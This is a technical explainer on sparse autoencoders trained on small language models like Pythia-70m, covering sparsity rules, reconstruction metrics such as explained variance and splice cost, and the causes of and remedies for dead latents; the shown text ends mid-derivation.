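# Dead latents and reconstruction quality in sparse autoencoders trained on small language models

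## How sparse autoencoders work and how they are scored

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers, revises that vector layer by layer, and uses the result to predict the next token. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train on these vectors, called activations. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one property the model represents, so that a person can identify which properties are represented at a given word. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's outputs by analyzing its internals.

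According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, so the dictionary has to be larger than that space. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more features than that must let their directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used SAEs to look for these overlapping directions in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. One of the hidden units, or latents, they found fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing its contribution mainly lowers the model's score for a following "s". The vector a latent adds to the reconstruction is its decoder direction. "Feature" is best kept for the property inside the language model, since a given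 latent may not match one.

Three problems recur in this work. Some latents never fire, so part of the dictionary is wasted. A reconstruction can score very well and still severely degrade the model's predictions when it replaces the real activation. Two training runs that differ only in random seed produce dictionaries that only partly overlap. These problems raise the questions of why latents die, what the usual reconstruction score (explained variance) measures, and how much these results vary with the random seed and the layer.

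### Pythia-70m and the residual stream

Much of the evidence comes from Pythia-70m, a very small language model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released it as the smallest of eight sizes in a suite built at the research group EleutherAI for controlled experiments. It has 6 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, 512-dimensional activations and 18.9 million parameters outside its embedding tables. It trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, and 154 snapshots of the training run are public. Each size also has a "deduped" version, a separate model trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. SAE papers use both versions. Pythia-160m has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, as does GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that papers often study alongside it.

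Researchers use Pythia-70m because it takes little compute, and studying the effects of seeds, layers and sparsity requires many SAEs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, had to train eight runs on it because no public release offered a second training seed. The model's training data and their order are also known, and Biderman and colleagues gave it separate input and output embedding matrices because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier. But an SAE can have more weights than the layers of such a small model. A public SAE with 32,768 latents on a 512-dimensional activation has about 33.6 million, compared with 18.9 million in the model's layers combined.

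SAEs can read from several places in a model. The usual one is the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In Pythia the two parts of a layer, attention (which moves information between tokens) and the MLP (which processes each token separately), work in parallel on the same input:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}(h^{(\ell)}) + \mathrm{MLP}(h^{(\ell)})$$

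"Layer 3" here means the residual stream after layer 3. Layer numbers start at 0, so Pythia-70m has layers 0 to 5. Neuronpedia's *1-RES-SM*, the public page of an SAE for the deduplicated version of Pythia-70m, lists the SAE's location as `blocks.1.hook_resid_post`, the residual stream just after layer 1.

### From activation to reconstruction

An SAE has an encoder, a rule that forces most latents to zero, and a decoder. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline:

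$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $p$ holds one score per latent, $\sigma$ is the sparsity rule, $z$ holds the latent activations and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder directions. The autoencoder subtracts the bias $b$ before encoding and adds it back at the end, so the latents only have to describe how a token's activation differs from this fixed vector.

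EleutherAI's public SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70m has 32,768 latents and uses up to 16 of them per token. When the model processes the word "court", for example, layer 3 represents it as a vector of 512 numbers. The SAE subtracts $b$ from this vector and multiplies the result by the encoder matrix to get 32,768 scores, one per latent. It keeps the 16 largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies each remaining score by its latent's decoder direction, which is a unit vector of 512 numbers, and adds the scaled vectors and $b$ to get the reconstruction.

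The lowest-scoring latents among the 16 are selected by a small margin. On the public TopK SAEs that Li measured, the score at the cutoff was only 6 to 15 percent of the largest score at the same position, and other latents scored just below it. In 84 percent of cases, zeroing a single layer 3 latent changed which latents the layer 4 SAE selected.

### Four rules for sparsity

If nothing encouraged sparsity, 32,768 latents could reconstruct a 512-dimensional vector in infinitely many ways, and none of them would be of particular interest. SAE designs differ mainly in how they make the latent activations sparse.

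The oldest of the four common rules is a ReLU with an L1 penalty. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero and passes positive ones through, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the latent activations and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. What one would like to penalise is the number of active latents, but a count gives training no slope to follow, and the sum does. The cost is shrinkage. Take a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1 and whose correct activation is $a$. Minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent always fires a little too weakly. (The fixed length matters too. Without it, an SAE could dodge the penalty by making its activations tiny and its decoder directions long.) Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage by freezing which latents were active and refitting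 their values. In ReLU SAEs the refitted values rose on average, and in TopK SAEs they did not.

A TopK autoencoder, like the one in the "court" example, keeps the $k$ largest scores, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone. The researcher can choose the sparsity directly by setting $k$, but the autoencoder uses the same $k$ for every token, however much or little there is to describe.

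Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened that constraint by applying the limit to a whole batch, keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations among $n$ tokens. For example, if $k$ is 2 and a batch has one token with scores 5, 4 and 3 and another with 1, 0.5 and 0.3, TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first and 1 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch comparison, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. On GPT-2 small, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. Those with one were mostly the marker that opens a text, where there isn't much to encode.

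JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Scores above the threshold pass unchanged and scores below it become zero, which avoids shrinkage and lets the number of active latents vary. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on the number of active latents. A tiny change in a threshold almost never changes that number, so the penalty's ordinary gradient can't be used to learn the threshold. They instead use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope when a score lands in a narrow window around the threshold. They show that this amounts to estimating the gradient of the average loss over many tokens, which isn't flat. Researchers normally have to find the right penalty weight by trial and error, but a variant of the penalty targets a chosen number of active latents.

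### L0, FVU and explained variance

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0$$

For a TopK SAE, L0 is $k$, provided at least $k$ scores are positive. L0 has to accompany any reconstruction score, because an SAE that is allowed to use more latents nearly always reconstructs better.

For reconstruction, the common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, FVU, and its complement, explained variance or EV. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define FVU as

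$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{EV} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error of a trivial rival that outputs $\bar{x}$ for every token. An FVU of 0 is perfect, 1 is no better than the rival, and worse than 1 is possible. The public layer 3 SAE from the "court" example has an FVU of 0.125 by Li's measurement, so its EV is 87.5 percent.

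The subtraction of the mean looks like a technicality. It can decide the result. Here are four tokens with two-dimensional activations whose mean is (10, 0), and an SAE that gets each of them wrong by exactly 1:

| Token | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) | (10, 1) | 1 | 4 | 104 |
| B | (10, −2) | (10, −1) | 1 | 4 | 104 |
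| C | (12, 0) | (11, 0) | 1 | 4 | 144 |
| D | (8, 0) | (9, 0) | 1 | 4 | 64 |
| Total | | | 4 | 16 | 416 |

With the mean subtracted, FVU is 4/16, or 0.25, and EV is 75 percent. Without that subtraction, the ratio is 4/416, which gives an apparent EV of 99 percent. An SAE that outputs (10, 0) for every token, and so doesn't distinguish between them, scores 0 percent with the mean subtracted and 96 percent without. The uncentred version overstates EV more when the mean is farther from zero relative to the spread around it.

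Published scores vary in this way. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports a relative error for Pythia-70m that divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, without subtracting a mean or squaring. On the four tokens above, this error averages about 0.10, which can't be compared with either 0.25 or 4/416. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes EV from the variance of the errors, which ignores any error common to all tokens. If all four reconstructions were shifted by 3 along the first axis, that version would still give 75 percent, while the FVU defined above would rise to 2.5.

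"Mean-subtracted" can refer to two operations. Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each activation's coordinates from that activation, then scale the result to length 1 before passing it to the SAE. They subtract the mean activation over the dataset only when they normalise the error.

Even the proper EV formula weights directions by how much the activations vary along them. If nearly all the variance lies along one direction (the first principal component, or PC1), EV mostly measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs that direction. Delisle and Tan therefore also compute a content FVU after projecting out PC1.

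### Splice cost

A more direct test puts the reconstruction back into the model. The researcher runs the language model on text, swaps the activation at the SAE's site for $\hat{x}$, lets the remaining layers run, and records how much worse the predictions get. Splice cost is the rise in cross-entropy, the model's average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{splice cost} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)$$

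Many papers convert this into a percentage called loss recovered, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(0)$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. The trouble is that zeroing the residual stream ruins the model, so the denominator is huge and mediocre SAEs score in the nineties. Gao and colleagues give a striking case of their own. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, recovers 98.2 percent of the loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

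On Pythia-70m, an SAE with high EV can also raise the model's loss substantially when spliced in. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an individual researcher's log, describes a layer 3 TopK SAE with $k = 8$ and an EV of 80.7 percent. Splicing it in raised the model's loss by 66 percent. A longer training run, on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million, raised EV only to 86.3 percent but halved the loss increase to 33 percent. These are single runs scored on about 51,000 tokens, and the 95 percent interval around the 66 percent figure is wide (roughly 53 to 83), so the exact sizes are not very reliable. The overall pattern is believable because prediction loss depends on some directions in activation space far more than their variance would suggest, and EV does not measure that dependence.

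### Dead latents and seeds

A dead latent is one that never fires, which in practice means that it did not fire on the text tested. The amount of text varies enormously between studies. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set a minimum rate of one firing per 10 million tokens and measured it on about 10.2 million, so a latent that fired once would fall just below the minimum. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate their predicted death rates for 100,000 samples. The death count in the research log above is based on its 51,000 evaluation tokens, and Mendoza-Smith's is based on a held-out set of 5,000.

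These windows give very different counts for the same SAE. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000. If its firings are independent, the chance that it stays silent through $N$ tokens is about $e^{-N/100{,}000}$. It would be wrongly counted as dead in about 95% of 5,000-token tests, 60% of 51,000-token tests and 37% of 100,000-token tests, but almost never in a 10-million-token test. In real text, a rare topic may fill one document and be absent from the next thousand, so short windows make this mistake even more often. A dead fraction means little unless the window is reported with it, and short windows most affect the rare, specific latents that a large dictionary is meant to find.

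The measured share of dead latents also depends on the length of training. In the same research log, the share of latents that fired at least once at layer 3 with $k = 32$ rose from 61.7 percent after 10 million training tokens to 94.7 percent after 100 million, so many of the silent latents in the short run were undertrained. Under a 10-million-token rule applied during training, no latent can count as dead until the run has passed 10 million tokens.

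A latent that is inactive on all the training data contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Small changes to its encoder weights don't affect the loss, so it receives no gradient. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died without countermeasures. In their 16-million-latent SAE, 7 percent were dead after they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added AuxK, an extra loss term that trains dead latents on the error left by the active ones.

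Which latents die, and what the others learn, also depends on the seed, the number that sets the SAE's random starting weights. In some studies the seed also sets the order of the training data, and the two effects are worth separating. Delisle and Tan varied the starting weights. Li trained six runs from different starting weights and two more that shared their starting weights but used different data orders. Latent 17 in one run has no connection to latent 17 in another, so comparing runs requires first matching their latents, usually by the cosine between their decoder directions.

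## Training experiments: what kills latents and what revives them

The chain rule shows why a silent latent gets no gradient on its own weights, which leaves ordinary training no direct way to revive it. Write $w_i$ for latent $i$'s row of the encoder matrix and $d_i$ for its decoder direction. For the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x-\hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,\sigma_i'\,\big[d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big]\,(x-b)$$

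where $\sigma_i'$ is 1 if the latent fires on this token and 0 if it doesn't. When the latent is silent, $z_i$ and $\sigma_i'$ are both zero and both gradients vanish, however badly the SAE reconstructs the token. The gradients of the latent's encoder bias and of the L1 penalty contain the same factor $\sigma_i'$, so they vanish too.

Dead latents sometimes revive by chance. A latent's score depends partly on the shared bias $b$, which keeps changing, and in a TopK SAE the score needed to reach the top $k$ shifts as the other latents change. But nothing steers a latent toward a useful direction while it is dead.

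How a latent reaches that state depends on the sparsity rule. Under an L1 penalty, the derivative of the loss with respect to an active latent is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

Training therefore raises the activation only if the dot product of the decoder direction with the part of $x$ still missing from the reconstruction exceeds $\lambda/2$. If a latent has a poor direction, training lowers its activation every time it fires, until it stops firing. A TopK SAE has no penalty, and a latent dies there when its score is never among the $k$ largest, even if the score is positive on many tokens.

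That competition can empty a dictionary when the directions resemble one another. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Faris Chaudhry, Keisuke Yano and Anthea Monod built artificial activations from 1,024 known directions in a 256-dimensional space, 16 at a time. With unrelated directions, a TopK SAE lost few latents. When all the directions shared a strong common component, 97.7 percent of its latents died at $k = 16$. (Activations built that way also have a large mean, which can kill latents by a separate route, so the test doesn't isolate competition completely.)

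### Resampling and the ultralow-density cluster

The early remedies were all for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and periodically reset the dead latents, which they called resampling. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they identified every latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random activations and, for each dead latent, drew one of those activations with probability proportional to its squared loss, so poorly reconstructed activations were more likely to be chosen. They rescaled that activation to length 1 and used it as the latent's new decoder direction.

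They pointed the latent's encoder row in the same direction, scaled it to a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows, and reset its encoder bias to zero. The short row makes the new latent fire weakly at first, so it doesn't disturb the others much. They also reset the Adam optimiser's stored statistics for every weight they had changed.

Resampling dead latents gave a lower loss and more latents that looked interpretable than leaving them alone or restarting them with random weights. It also made the loss jump at each reset, and resampling too often made training diverge. Bricken and colleagues offered this as practical advice based on anecdotal evidence and did not run careful ablations. Resampling was still in use in 2026, when Mendoza-Smith applied a resampling rule to Pythia-70m SAEs.

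Many latents avoided the reset but were still not useful. Bricken and colleagues plotted how frequently each latent fired and often found two peaks, one near one token in 100,000 and another near one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer group were. They named the rarer group the ultralow-density cluster and called its members "de facto dead".

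Resampling would miss these latents because its check covers 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations at 8,192 per step. A latent that fires once in 10 million activations would be expected to fire about ten times in that window, so it would count as alive. Under the 10-million-token rule that later became common, the same latent has about a 37 percent chance of counting as dead. With longer training, more latents in the cluster stopped firing entirely.

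Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published his summary with their paper. He found no strictly dead latents, but about 60 percent of his dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder rows of these latents nearly all pointed the same way, while their decoder directions did not. On one input, 95 percent of them fired together. An SAE trained from another seed had the same common encoder direction, which suggested that it came from the language model rather than from the randomness of one run. Nanda could not work out what the direction meant. When he forced a new SAE's encoder to be perpendicular to it, another cluster formed around a different direction.

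Anthropic's interpretability team proposed an explanation in the February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, its series of informal research notes. A few of the transformer's neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset, and the cluster latents put nearly all their encoder weight on those neurons. The SAE subtracts its bias $b$ before encoding, so the encoder gets almost the same nonzero input from each of these neurons on every token, and the weight on that input acts as an extra negative bias. For example, if $b$ is 0.2 on a neuron that stays near zero, the encoder's input there is always about −0.2, and an encoder weight of 3 lowers the latent's score by about 0.6 on every token.

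If a latent never found a useful decoder direction, the gradient lowers its score each time it fires, partly by lowering its real bias and partly by building up this substitute bias. Meanwhile, its weights on all the other neurons shrink toward zero. Every such latent ends up with the same encoder direction because $b$ is the same for all of them. On this account, the underlying problem is that the L1 penalty kills latents before they find anything useful to represent, and the shared direction is only a symptom of this.

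The team called this a possible explanation. It fits Nanda's odd findings well, including the agreement between seeds, since two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn similar biases. But it concerns MLP neurons, which the residual stream doesn't have, so it is at best an analogy for Pythia-70m's usual SAEs. A large mean activation may play a similar role in the residual stream.

### Ghost gradients and the April 2024 recipe

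A month before that explanation, the same team had published a replacement for resampling in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The method, called ghost gradients, adds a loss term that gives dead latents an artificial gradient. The SAE first reconstructs the activation as usual and records the error. It then runs a second pass using only the latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. The exponential and its slope are always positive, so even a latent with a strongly negative score produces some output and gets some gradient.

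Training scales the ghost output to half the length of the reconstruction error and penalises the squared distance between the two, with the penalty scaled to match the ordinary reconstruction loss. Because the ghost output is always shorter than the error, the gradient tends to raise the dead latents' scores and turn their decoder directions toward what the live latents failed to reconstruct.

Ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampling at the same number of live latents. They roughly doubled the compute, which Anthropic thought worthwhile because more than half the latents in very large SAEs could end up dead even with resampling.

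In February 2024, Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse, so ghost gradients were doing more than reviving dead latents. They still greatly improved results on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. The March 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported that, after bug fixes and other changes to the training setup, the team no longer saw a meaningful gain from several of its earlier interventions. Its page on ghost gradients now refers readers to that update.

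In April the team published a recipe with no revival step at all. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for that month, fewer than 1 percent of latents were dead at the end of training, counting a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million samples. The main changes were:

- Decoder directions could have any length, and the L1 penalty multiplied each latent's activation by the length of its direction. The team believed that this mattered most.
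- The encoder started as the transpose of the decoder.
- The penalty weight $\lambda$ started at zero and rose to its full value over the first 5 percent of training.
- The learning rate, 0.00005 by default, fell to zero over the last 20 percent.

The encoder formula also dropped the subtraction of $b$, which removes the substitute bias that the February note had blamed. Increasing $\lambda$ slowly at the start of training also fits that note's explanation, because it gives a latent time to find a useful direction before the penalty becomes strong. These connections are my inference, since no experiment separates the effects of the changes and the team said it had not tested every decision on its own.

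The recipe had worked up to a few million latents, but dead latents reappeared at larger sizes. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE from the same year with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

### Tied initialisation and AuxK

The standard defences against dead latents in TopK SAEs come from Gao and colleagues, who combined tied initialisation with AuxK. Tied initialisation draws each decoder direction at random and points the latent's encoder row in the same direction. Training can then move the two apart.

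The gradient formulas suggest why initialization matters. Early in training the reconstruction is close to $b$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to an active latent's activation is about $-2\,d_i\cdot(x-b)$. With tied weights and no encoder bias, a latent fires only if $d_i\cdot(x-b)$ is positive, so training strengthens it on the tokens where it fires. With independent random encoder and decoder weights, the decoder direction is as likely to point away from $x-b$ as toward it, so about half of the latents that fire make the reconstruction worse. Training lowers their activations before they have learned anything.

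AuxK handles the latents that die anyway. Training flags a latent as dead after a set number of silent tokens, typically 10 million. On each token it takes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$, picks the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest scores (typically 512), and uses them alone to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|^2$$

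with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) spells out a detail of its own version: training holds $e$ fixed, so the extra term changes only the dead latents and their decoder directions and leaves the live ones alone.

Suppose the live latents leave a reconstruction error of $(0.6, 0.8)$ on some token, and AuxK selects one dead latent with decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and score 0.1. Its reconstruction of the error is $(0.1, 0)$, which leaves $(0.5, 0.8)$. Before multiplying by $\alpha$, the gradient on its activation is −1, so training raises its score, and the gradient on its decoder direction is $(-0.1, -0.16)$, so training turns the direction toward the remaining error. Under the main loss alone, both gradients would be zero. If the score rises far enough, the latent enters the ordinary top $k$ and the main loss trains it instead.

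AuxK resembles ghost gradients, but it reuses scores that the encoder has already computed, so it adds only about 10 percent to the compute needed for training. Gao and colleagues tested the defences on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and $k = 32$. The death rate of up to 90 percent mentioned earlier comes from runs with neither defence. With one or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell, and they attribute most of the improvement to the combination. They did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so its 7 percent death rate may overstate the share of latents that the method leaves dead.

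AuxK has also worked on other kinds of data. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trains SAEs on text embeddings used for medical search, reports that AuxK cut the share of dead latents from 29.4 to 0.41 percent at $k = 64$, or from 2,713 latents to 38. The result rests on three seeds, and the 95 percent interval on the remaining count is wide (plus or minus 116), but the drop is far larger than that uncertainty.

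An auxiliary loss does not always prevent dead latents. On the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the number of dead latents increased in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15 despite this loss, and increased more in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, at intervals much longer than the window for counting them as dead. They closely resemble the ultralow-density cluster of 2023, but these SAEs have no L1 penalty that could have caused them.

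Anthropic's next recipe, in the January issue of *Circuits Updates* (2025), uses JumpReLU and adds a small penalty that applies only to latents that don't fire. The penalty pulls their scores up toward the threshold, so a silent latent gets a gradient on every token instead of none. The team found this "extremely helpful" against dead latents, though again it had not tested the parts of the recipe extensively.

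The same recipe initializes the encoder biases so that each of the $m$ latents fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of the data. That is 1 percent of tokens for a dictionary of a million latents and 31 percent for one of 32,768. For the 8,192-latent dictionaries common on Pythia-70m, the fraction exceeds 1, so the rule would not work there without changes.

### Learning rate and optimiser settings

The optimiser is important, but there is little evidence on how it affects dead latents, and none of the results below comes from a controlled test on Pythia-70m. Bricken and colleagues list the choice of optimiser, a learning rate that is too high, batches that are too small, repetitive data and too many training steps among the causes of dead latents, but they don't report the number of dead latents for each. Their sweep of learning rates found that lower rates, given enough steps, produced a lower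 loss and more latents in the interpretable group. Gao and colleagues noticed that the number of dead latents fell when they lowered the learning rate late in a run, though they call this anecdotal. They also found that the highest rate at which training still converges shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a rate that suits a small dictionary can be too high for a large one.

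### Dead counts on Pythia-70m at three values of k

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of the deduplicated Pythia-70m for 1 billion tokens. Every run used tied initialisation, AuxK and a learning rate of 0.001. AuxK kept nearly all latents alive at $k = 64$ (0.17 percent dead) and $k = 128$ (1.4 percent dead), but 69.3 percent were dead at $k = 256$.

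They also report how many latents fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million held-out tokens, or about once in 13,100. Subtracting both groups from the total leaves the latents that fire, but rarely:

| $k$ | Dead | At least 100 firings | Rare but not dead | Rare latents, out of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17% | 97.3% | 2.5% | about 210 |
| 128 | 1.4% | 89.4% | 9.2% | about 750 |
| 256 | 69.3% | 21.4% | 9.3% | about 760 |

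The last two columns are approximate. Lim and colleagues don't state how many tokens a latent had to go without firing to count as dead, and the shares with at least 100 firings come from a single seed. Even so, between $k = 64$ and $k = 128$ dead latents rise by about 100 and rare ones by more than 500, so the dead count alone would leave out most of the change.

At $k = 256$ the surviving latents also fire very often. About 1,750 of them pass the threshold of 100 firings, and they have to fill nearly all of the 256 places on each token, so the average one fires on roughly 15 percent of tokens, compared with 0.8 percent at $k = 64$. A latent that fires this often is unlikely to represent anything specific.

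Lim and colleagues report the collapse without explaining it, so any cause is an inference. The most likely cause is that $k = 256$ is half the width of Pythia-70m's activations, which have 512 dimensions. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the width, and they found that latents fire densely in that range. With $k$ this large, a TopK SAE may reconstruct well using a small set of latents that fire often, which leaves little for the others to add. AuxK can train a dead latent to match the remaining error, but the latent still has to outrank the ones that fire often before it can fire.

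The optimiser settings may contribute too. The learning rate is 20 times Anthropic's April 2024 default, and $k_{\text{aux}}$ is 512, whereas Gao and colleagues' rule of thumb (a power of two near half the width) would give 256. Neither can be the full explanation, since both were the same in the runs at $k = 64$ and 128.

A larger $k$ doesn't always kill latents. In *Explanations that Transfer*, without AuxK, the share of dead latents on one set of embeddings fell from 29.4 percent at $k = 64$ to 14.1 percent at 128 and 4.1 percent at 256. This is expected, since letting more latents fire on each token gives each one more chances. Together with the rise at low L0 in *SynthSAEBench*, this suggests that latents can die at either extreme, when too few can fire on each token or when so many can that a few frequently active ones suffice. Training at $k = 256$ on a model with wider activations,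 or at several learning rates on this one, would test this.

### Whether fewer dead latents means better reconstruction

Gao and colleagues say that dead latents make reconstruction substantially worse. They also found that tied initialisation substantially reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 small, although it changes the whole course of training, not just how many latents stay alive.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, on the larger model Gemma-2-2B, between standard SAEs and a version whose encoder uses a score based on cosine similarity. Without an auxiliary loss, 54 to 69 percent of latents died in the standard SAEs and at most 0.1 percent in the cosine version, which explained 3.9 to 6.7 percent more variance. With the auxiliary loss, at least 99 percent of latents survived in both, and the two versions' explained variance differed by at most 0.4 percent. The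 reconstruction gap closed when the gap in dead latents did, as one would expect if dead latents had caused it.

On Pythia-70m the evidence seems to go the other way. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* introduces the adaptive elastic net SAE, or AEN-SAE, which uses a ReLU and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_i w_i\,|z_i| + \lambda_2\|z\|^2$$

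The weight $w_i$ depends on a running average of the latent's past activations. The squared term favors splitting activation between similar latents. If two latents have the same decoder direction and their activations need to sum to $a$, the L1 penalty with equal weights is the same however they split it. The squared penalty is $a^2$ if only one latent activates and $a^2/2$ if they split it evenly, so both tend to stay active.

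Chaudhry, Yano and Monod trained both kinds of SAE on layer 3, using 4,096 latents, about 205 million tokens and three seeds. They counted a latent as dead if it did not activate for 10,000 training steps, or tens of millions of tokens.

| Target L0 | TopK dead | AEN-SAE dead | TopK EV | AEN-SAE EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |

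At L0 values of 32 and 128, the AEN-SAE had far fewer dead latents but explained 4 to 5 percentage points less variance. At an L0 of 16, it had more dead latents and also explained less variance. On the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, at an L0 of about 32, it reduced the share of dead latents from 88.0 to 55.4 percent, but explained variance fell from 50.5 to 19.9 percent.

The TopK baseline had neither AuxK nor tied initialisation, so the comparison doesn't show that AEN-SAEs keep more latents alive than TopK SAEs trained in the usual way. On the same layer at $k = 128$, Lim and colleagues found 1.4 percent of latents dead, against 12.0 percent for this baseline, but they used twice as many latents, five times as many tokens and possibly a different window.

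The paper's explanation of why its method leaves fewer dead latents also contradicts its own formula. It attributes the improvement to the weights $w_i$, because they supposedly penalise the most active latents most. But $w_i$ shrinks as a latent's average activation grows, so the most active latents get the smallest penalty and the least active get the largest. The squared term is a more plausible cause, but it can only keep latents from dying. It can't revive dead ones because its gradient, like that of every other term, is zero for a latent that doesn't activate.

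The two sets of results are compatible once one separates the number of live latents from the way the SAE was trained. Gao and colleagues' claim concerns dead latents as lost capacity, and their scaling law gives a rough idea of the price. At $k = 32$, the law they fitted to SAEs on GPT-4 comes to

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

for $n$ latents. If dead latents simply reduce $n$, losing 90 percent of a 4,096-latent dictionary raises FVU by about 0.18. Losing 13.9 percent, as the TopK baseline did at $k = 32$, raises it by about 0.01. The law comes from a different model and much larger dictionaries, so these are orders of magnitude at best, but one point of EV is well short of the four points that separate the two designs.

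The rest of the difference probably comes from the AEN-SAE's penalties, which shrink activations. At an L0 of 128, its reconstructions had 88 percent of the original activations' total magnitude, compared with 95 percent for TopK. Reviving latents should therefore help a good deal when most of the dictionary is dead and very little when a tenth of it is, and a change to the training objective can easily outweigh the benefit. Dead counts are useful for comparing reconstruction only between SAEs with the same objective, width and L0.

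## Mathematical analysis: why latents can be dead before training starts

On some models, most latents are dead before the first training step, although resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK all treat dead latents as a fault that develops during training. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2 small, but 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to the mean activation, which in some models is very large compared with how much the activations vary.

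### Shifts and signals

At the start of training both biases are zero, and each latent's encoder row $w_i$ is a random vector of length 1. Write $\mu$ for the mean activation (the $\bar{x}$ of the FVU formula). A latent's score on an activation $x$ then has two parts:

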